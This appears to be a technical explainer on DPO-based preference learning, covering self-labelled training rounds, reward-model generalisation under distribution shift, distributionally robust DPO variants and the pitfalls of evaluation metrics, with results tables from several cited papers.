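The hypothesis predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 percentage point for these summaries, compared with 10 to 12 points for full summaries across different amounts of data.

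Another test replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. A judge that knows the reference summary can compute this score, but a generator that knows it could copy the summary. Online DPO did not improve the score here either. A second pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the model had not reached the maximum.

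Both results fit the hypothesis, but each also has a simpler explanation. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and a reward model cannot learn to predict overlap with a reference summary it is never given. A comparison of reward models supports the hypothesis more directly. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

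In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, implicit reward models recognised correct Hamiltonian cycles but could not generate them. This is evidence against the difficulty of generation being the general reason why implicit rewards are less accurate. But it supports the other half of the argument, that a model can be able to judge responses without being able to use that ability when it generates them.

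### When the model labels its own samples

If judging is easier than generating, a model might improve by judging its own responses. In self-labelled DPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt and ranks them, using either its implicit reward or, in self-rewarding versions, grades it is prompted to give. DPO then trains the policy on preference pairs taken from these rankings, and the cycle repeats.

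Suppose a model labels new responses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities of its own implicit reward, training is exact, and the policy can express any distribution. The derivation of DPO then shows that another round with the original reference policy changes nothing, because the current policy already fits these labels perfectly. If the current policy becomes the new reference policy, another round applies the old preferences a second time.

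For example, suppose the original policy gives responses A and B equal probability, and training on human labels with β at 1 raises A to 60%. If the implicit reward always measures the change since the original policy, the next three self-labelled rounds raise A to 69%, 84% and 96%. These rounds strengthen the model's preference for A, as a smaller β would, without teaching it anything new about A and B. The usual practice of always marking the higher-scoring response as chosen raises A's probability faster.

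If the model ranks responses correctly, giving its top-ranked response more often improves its answers without any new labels. The gains end once it nearly always gives that response. If it mistakenly ranks B above A, the same process makes it almost certain to give B over A. A real network can also generalise from one response to another, so its behaviour may not follow this calculation exactly.

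Results differ on how well models rank their own samples. Swamy and colleagues used DPO-trained models to choose among summaries from a DPO policy, and the chosen summaries had a higher win rate than the policy's ordinary ones. A separate reward model was considerably better at the same task. Tang and colleagues found that their policies could not rank their own samples significantly better than chance at any stage of training. Their models were mostly smaller, and they tested ranking on random pairs, which differs from choosing the best of many responses, where only the top choice has to be good.

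A separate reward model avoids the circularity, but repeated rounds can still count its scores several times. Kim and colleagues show this for REBEL, a method that fits differences in implicit reward to a reward model's scores and uses the previous round's policy as the new reference. After K exact rounds at the same β, the policy is

π_K(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( K · r(x, y) / β )

Five rounds at a β of 0.1 are therefore equivalent to a single round at 0.02. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, REBEL's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% in the fifth. Subtracting all of the implicit reward already learned would avoid the repetition in theory, but they subtracted only a small part, for stability. With this change, the win rate rose in every round, reaching 44.1% in the fifth.

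Keeping the original reference policy prevents this repetition, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the small preference model ranked the policy's responses less accurately as they moved further from the original pairs. Further rounds trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes. New human comparisons of those responses could correct these mistakes.

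## How robustness to the data distribution is tested

Tang and colleagues' preference model became less accurate as the policy changed. Researchers test robustness to such changes by varying something between training and test and measuring how much accuracy falls. A model can pass one test and fail another, so a good result has to be interpreted according to what the researchers varied.

### What a test can change

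The probability of a particular labelled pair is the product of three factors, for the prompt, the two responses and the label:

P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂)

Tests differ in which of these factors they change.

| What changes | Example | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reddit posts in training, news articles in the test | The learned preferences carry over to new subjects |
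| Source of the responses | A different model answers the same prompts | The reward can rank text unlike the training responses |
| Mix of annotators or groups | A small group in training is half of the test population | Minorities do not pay heavily for the majority's tastes |
| Label noise | Some training labels are wrong, test labels are clean | Training recovers the preference behind faulty labels |
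| Frequency of comparisons | The same pairs appear in different proportions | The result does not depend on how often each pair appears |

Changing the source of the responses tests coverage most directly. Changing the annotators gives results that are harder to interpret, because it can change which response is correct. If most training annotators like long answers and most test users like short ones, a closer fit to the training labels lowers the test score. A method can then do well only by learning weaker preferences or by using information about who the users are.

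Tests with faulty training labels come closest to measuring whether a model can exceed its labellers. Random errors average out with enough data, even if an attacker reverses 40% of the labels at random. If the attacker instead reverses the labels on the pairs with the largest differences in quality, every label on those pairs is wrong, and the model can rank them correctly only by generalising from the other pairs.

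### Reward models under prompt and response shift

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the first two changes. They compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate, explicit reward model, starting from the same language model and the same preference pairs, and measured how often each gave the preferred response in a new pair the higher reward.

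For prompt shift, both reward models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same labellers judged both sets, so a change of taste should not explain a drop in accuracy. Changing the prompts also changed the responses, because summaries of news stories differ from summaries of Reddit posts. For response shift, the prompts came from UltraFeedback throughout, but two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote the test responses and GPT-4 labelled them. The explicit reward model was more accurate under both kinds of shift.

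Lin and colleagues also changed every aspect of the data at once by training three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one dataset at a time and testing them on five others. The table gives the average accuracy over the three models. "Arena" is a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena with users' own preferences.

| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
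|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

The two kinds of reward were about equally accurate on their own datasets, but the implicit reward was nearly 3 points worse on the others. The largest gap in any setting was 7 points.

Moving to other datasets lowered accuracy by about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one, a much larger effect than the choice of reward model had. Some of that drop may reflect harder test pairs. Keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data removes this problem. The next table shows the results of doing this for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the implicit reward's accuracy first and the explicit one's second.

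| Training data | Test on UltraFeedback | Test on Anthropic's dialogues | Test on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 74.2%, 77.7% | 56.8%, 58.0% | 71.1%, 74.4% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 60.1%, 63.9% | 70.8%, 70.4% | 62.6%, 67.4% |
| Arena | 67.0%, 66.2% | 52.4%, 54.2% | 72.9%, 74.1% |

An explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on the Arena pairs as one trained on Arena itself. On Anthropic's dialogues, however, the same model scored 12 points lower than one trained on them. "Out of distribution" results can therefore range from no loss of accuracy to near-chance accuracy.

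The gap between the two rewards also affected later training. Ordinary DPO raised the 2-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds on new prompts raised it to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the samples, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

This evidence is from 2024 and concerns small models, and tuning could explain part of the result. Lin and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on UltraFeedback, where the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's implicit reward ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% depending on the settings. That range is nearly as wide as the average gap under distribution shift.

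In their newer comparison, Razin and colleagues also found implicit rewards weaker on reworded responses, but stronger on maths and code after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite for their small Gemma model. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, an earlier version of the reward-model benchmark used to test AuxDPO, the explicit reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. After training on Arena, the order reversed, and the explicit model scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. So which kind of reward generalises better to new subjects seems to depend partly on the training data.

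Response shift can also distort training. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 responses arranged along a line, with the policy's most common response at one point and the best response at another. When pairs were drawn evenly from the line, the response that DPO pushed up most strongly could lie beyond the best one. When pairs were drawn from the policy, DPO's updates resembled those of a method modelled on PPO. The simulation treats the responses' logits as nearly independent, so it leaves out the shared features that can make a language model extrapolate well or badly.

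### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Engineers can also prepare for a shift during training. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a certain distance of the data:

minimise over π the maximum, over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, of the average DPO loss on pairs from Q

Here P is the distribution of the training pairs, D measures the distance between distributions, and the radius ρ limits how large the shift can be. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary DPO. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the choice of D matters as much as the radius, because it determines which shifts the training protects against.

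*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions of distributionally robust DPO. One of them, KL-DPO, measures the distance between data distributions by KL divergence. Its worst-case distribution keeps the same preference pairs but weights each one in proportion to exp(loss / τ), so pairs that the model ranks badly count for more. A smaller τ makes the weights more unequal.

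Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues published in 2025, also reweights the pairs, but in the opposite direction. It minimises

−τ log( average of exp(−loss / τ) )

which gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−loss / τ). The table shows both sets of weights for three invented pairs at τ = 1.

| Loss on the pair | DPO | KL-DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 19% | 34% |
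| 2.0 | 33% | 70% | 9% |

A pair can have a high loss because it expresses a minority's preference, in which case it deserves more weight, or because someone labelled it wrongly, in which case it deserves less. The loss alone doesn't show which. Both methods count as distributionally robust, but they protect against different problems, and each could worsen the problem the other addresses. For some of their larger models, Xu and colleagues also set τ to an extreme value, 0.005, at which a difference in loss of only 0.02 multiplies a pair's weight by about 55.

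Their other version, Wasserstein DPO, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Its worst case can therefore alter the pairs themselves. Finding that worst case exactly is impractical, so training uses an approximation:

loss = average DPO loss + ρ · √( average of ‖∇_z loss‖² )

where z is a numerical representation of the pair. The second term penalises a policy whose loss would change sharply if the text changed slightly.

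For a policy that is linear in known features, Xu and colleagues prove that with robust training on n preference pairs, the error in the learned weights shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. To halve the bound, robust training needs 16 times as many pairs and DPO needs four times as many. They leave open whether a better proof could close the gap. The guarantee also assumes that every distribution within the radius covers every direction of the feature space, so it applies only when coverage is already good.

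Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, divide the worst case into three parts, each with its own radius. Their method gives more weight to groups with a high loss, shifts the numerical embedding of each prompt in a direction that raises the loss, and allows for some wrong labels. If up to a share ρ of labels could be wrong, the loss on a pair with implicit reward margin m becomes

−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

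At ρ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, the same margin that fits an 80% preference. TPO therefore trains on a single label as if one labeller in five had disagreed, which gives it a finite target that DPO lacks.

Other versions protect against changes in only one part of the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) allows a limited share of the probability to move to different prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps prompts and responses fixed and varies only the labels, on the grounds that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but not disagreement between people.

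### Results under shift

Jian and Yang compared the methods on a small artificial task. The model completed social-media posts from their first few tokens, and the preference labels rewarded a mixture of fear and anger. During training, fear had a weight of 0.8 and anger 0.2, and the preference shift swapped these weights. The prompt shift replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. The group shift made six unequal clusters of examples equally common. The table shows average ranking accuracy over three runs.

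| Model and method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, DPO | 86.9% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Dr. DPO | 84.8% | 81.7% | 82.8% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Wasserstein DPO | 84.9% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, TPO | 87.0% | 84.6% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | 88.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
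| Llama 3.2 1B, Dr. DPO | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wasserstein DPO | 87.5% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TPO | 90.6% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 88.3% | 88.3% |

TPO has the highest average accuracy in every column, but a higher score under shift does not necessarily mean greater robustness. For the Qwen model, TPO's lead over DPO grew from 0.1 points without a shift to between 2.3 and 2.8 points with one, which suggests robustness. For the Llama model, the lead shrank from 1.8 points without a shift to between 0.9 and 1.3 points with one, so TPO was just better at ranking pairs, with or without a shift. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained about 5 points both with and without a shift.

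The shifts were also mild. Swapping the weights of fear and anger should reverse many labels if the two emotions compete, but DPO lost only 2 to 4 points, so the two criteria must agree on most of the test pairs.

Jian and Yang reversed some of the training labels and tested on clean ones. The best method depended on which labels they reversed and how many. When they reversed labels at random, rDPO, which was built for that kind of noise, did best. When they reversed the pairs with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low error rates and TPO did well at high ones.

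In a similar task, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded fear. DPO's performance fell considerably as the test moved towards anger, while KL-DPO and Wasserstein DPO stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained a Llama model on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five objectives. Their methods beat DPO on all five, including those used in training. As with TPO on Llama, this may be a general improvement rather than resistance to shift specifically.

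The advantage largely disappears on general benchmarks. Jian and Yang trained Llama 3.2 1B on UltraFeedback prompts and averaged its scores on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. DPO averaged 28.30, Wasserstein DPO 28.00, Dr. DPO 28.95 and TPO 28.77. These differences are too small to show that any method is better.

Xu and colleagues report much larger gains on the same tests. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KL-DPO scored 22% to 24% on mathematics, compared with 3% for DPO, and 72% to 75% on instruction following, compared with 62%. But in Jian and Yang's experiments, DPO on the same starting model scored 19.5% on mathematics and 75.4% on instruction following. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but most of KL-DPO's gain may come from avoiding damage that a better DPO run would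 also have avoided. KL-DPO did worse than DPO on multi-step reasoning, scoring 34% to 36% compared with 44%.

### Why nearby distributions leave out distant responses

The worst-case distribution in KL-DPO only reweights the preference pairs already in the dataset. Any distribution that gives probability to an unseen pair has infinite KL divergence from the dataset, so no finite radius includes it. For example, if every recipe in the dataset contains a tablespoon of salt, so does every recipe in the worst case.

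Wasserstein DPO can reach new responses, but only those close to stored ones. In the gradient approximation, an altered pair also keeps its original label. Closeness in a numerical representation is an unreliable guide to preference, because adding the word "not" barely changes a text but can reverse which answer is correct. The theory behind the approximation also uses a radius proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. With 100 times as many pairs, the protected region would be a tenth as wide, although the trained policy might move just as far from the data. TPO excludes new responses, because Jian and Yang fix the stored response pairs by giving any change to them an infinite cost.

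A very large radius would not solve the problem. Distant responses have no labels showing which are good, so the worst case could assign them any preference, and the safest choice would be to leave the policy almost unchanged. TPO's label term has this effect once ρ reaches 0.5, because the best margin is then zero and the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses. χPO and PEPO deal with missing responses more directly, by limiting how much probability those responses can gain.

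### Uneven comparison counts

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, address rarely compared responses by subtracting a penalty κ from each estimated reward. The resulting policy is

π_robust(y | x) ∝ π_DPO(y | x) · exp( −κ(x, y) / β )

so engineers can apply the penalty to an existing DPO model without retraining it. The size of κ depends on how well comparisons connect a response to the others. The mathematics is that of an electrical network, in which each comparison conducts a little current. If labellers compare responses 1 and 3 a hundred times and responses 2 and 3 once, the resistance between 1 and 2 is 1/100 + 1, or 1.01. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the single comparison, and more comparisons of 1 and 3 would hardly reduce it.

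In a gridworld (a simple simulated maze) with very uneven comparison counts, the robust policy earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke safety constraints 73% less often. However, Ahmed and colleagues tested the policy by doubling the environment's randomness. To test sensitivity to the comparison counts, they would have needed to change the counts and keep the environment fixed.

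Their language-model test used a different penalty, computed from how clearly the DPO model separated the two responses to a prompt. On Anthropic's dialogues, ranking accuracy stayed at 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The theory is also hard to apply to ordinary preference datasets, because it requires comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt and a typical dataset compares only two.

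### Spurious cues

A model can also fail after a distribution shift because it has learned from the circumstances in which its data were labelled. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers circumstances that influence both prompts and labels. In Anthropic's dialogues, for example, some annotators looked for helpful answers and others probed the model for harmful ones. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers with preferences inferred from votes, each community has its own questions and tastes.

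Their method, causal DPO, aims to average over these contexts:

adjusted preference = Σ P(context) · P( y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, context )

Suppose 90% of annotators in the harmlessness task prefer a refusal when someone asks how to pick a lock, compared with 20% in the helpfulness task. If 95% of such prompts come from the harmlessness task, the preference for refusing is 86.5% in the raw data and 55% when both tasks get equal weight. Equal weighting removes the link between the subject and the task, but 55% isn't obviously the more genuine preference, because safety may well be the right criterion for some requests.

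The algorithm printed in the paper also doesn't appear to compute this average. It inserts each context into the prompt in turn but keeps the pair's original label, whichever task the label came from. For the lock-picking prompt, a perfect fit would then give 86.5% in both contexts, so averaging the two values would change nothing. Estimating the two preferences separately would require keeping each label with its own context.

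The table shows the results on Anthropic's dialogues. Accuracy is for held-out pairs. The win rate is against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, causal DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, causal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
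| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

On SHP, causal DPO improved accuracy by 3 to 6 points and the win rate by 0.5 to 2.2. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that Le and colleagues used 256 test pairs. The standard error of each accuracy would then be about 3 points, larger than any of the accuracy gains in the table.

The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the spurious cues were still useful at test time. A better test would be to train on some Reddit communities and evaluate on others, or to reverse the link between subject and task.

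### How each measure can mislead

For the largest model in the table, causal DPO had higher accuracy than DPO but a lower win rate. Chance could explain this, but the two measures can also disagree for reasons other than chance.

Measured ranking accuracy depends on the quality of the test labels. Suppose a labeller mislabels 10% of pairs at random and another 10% because they favour longer responses. A model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with 80% of the labels. A model that has learned the labeller's length bias but makes no other mistakes agrees with 90%, so it scores higher despite ranking fewer pairs correctly. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same labeller therefore cannot show that a model has exceeded the labeller.

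Researchers also define ranking accuracy in different ways. Lin and colleagues compared implicit rewards, whereas Gopalan and colleagues compared the policy's log probabilities, including in AuxDPO's out-of-domain tests. Neither method measures what the model writes, and the two can disagree. For example, if the reference policy makes the worse response fifty times as likely as the better one and training reduces that ratio to three, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the log probability doesn't.

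Win rates measure what the model writes, but not how much better or worse each response is. A model that is slightly better on 90% of prompts and dangerously wrong on the other 10% could win 90% of comparisons. Win rates also reflect the judge's biases, including the familiar bias towards length. A Qwen judge may also favour the style of Qwen models, although TinyLlama's win rates above 50% suggest that this stylistic bias does not fully explain Le and colleagues' results.

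Exact-answer benchmarks avoid these disagreements about taste, but their scores depend on presentation as well as knowledge. When the same starting model scores 3% on a mathematics test after one training method and 24% after another, one of the methods may have changed how the model sets out its answers more than what it can solve. Average scores can hide such changes, as well as losses like KL-DPO's on multi-step reasoning. Exact-answer benchmarks also provide little information about tone, tact or the other qualities that preference data usually express.

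### A test that separates the four limits

Programming tasks would make a good setting because automatic tests can measure correctness and a clock can measure speed. Researchers could use the same model and tasks throughout, and build a separate preference dataset for each limit.

| Limit | How to build the pairs | Evidence that the model exceeds them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing responses | Leave out all programs that use recursion | Correct recursive programs become more common relative to incorrect ones |
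| Quality of chosen responses | Use only programs that pass at most 60% of the tests | The model's programs beat the best chosen ones and those it wrote before training |
| Label errors | Reverse some labels at random, and in other pairs prefer the longer program even when it is worse | The model ranks both kinds of pair more accurately than the labels do |
| Goals the pairs do not express | Match chosen and rejected programs on speed | Equally correct programs run faster than before training |

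The comparison with the model before training matters because a model that already passes 80% of the tests can beat the best chosen program without learning anything. In the dataset without recursion, the ratio of correct to incorrect programs matters more than the total, because DPO can move probability to unseen responses without distinguishing good from bad.

Each dataset needs two control runs, one with random labels and one with fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone. If an improvement also appears with random labels, it did not come from the preferences. To find out what fresh samples add, researchers could do one run where a reward model fitted to the original pairs labels new programs, and another where the automatic tests label them. Only the test labels add new information about correctness.

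They could then repeat everything with unfamiliar tasks and compare how much performance each method loses, not just the final scores. The test sets have to be large enough, because at an accuracy of around 65%, a comparison of two models on separate sets of 256 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points, more than the average gap that Lin and colleagues found. With 5,000 pairs each, the standard error is just under 1 point, and testing both models on the same pairs usually reduces it further. They would also need several training runs with different random seeds, because a larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

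The same design could work for qualities that no program can check, such as tact, but people would have to label the test pairs, with more time or better information than the original labellers had.
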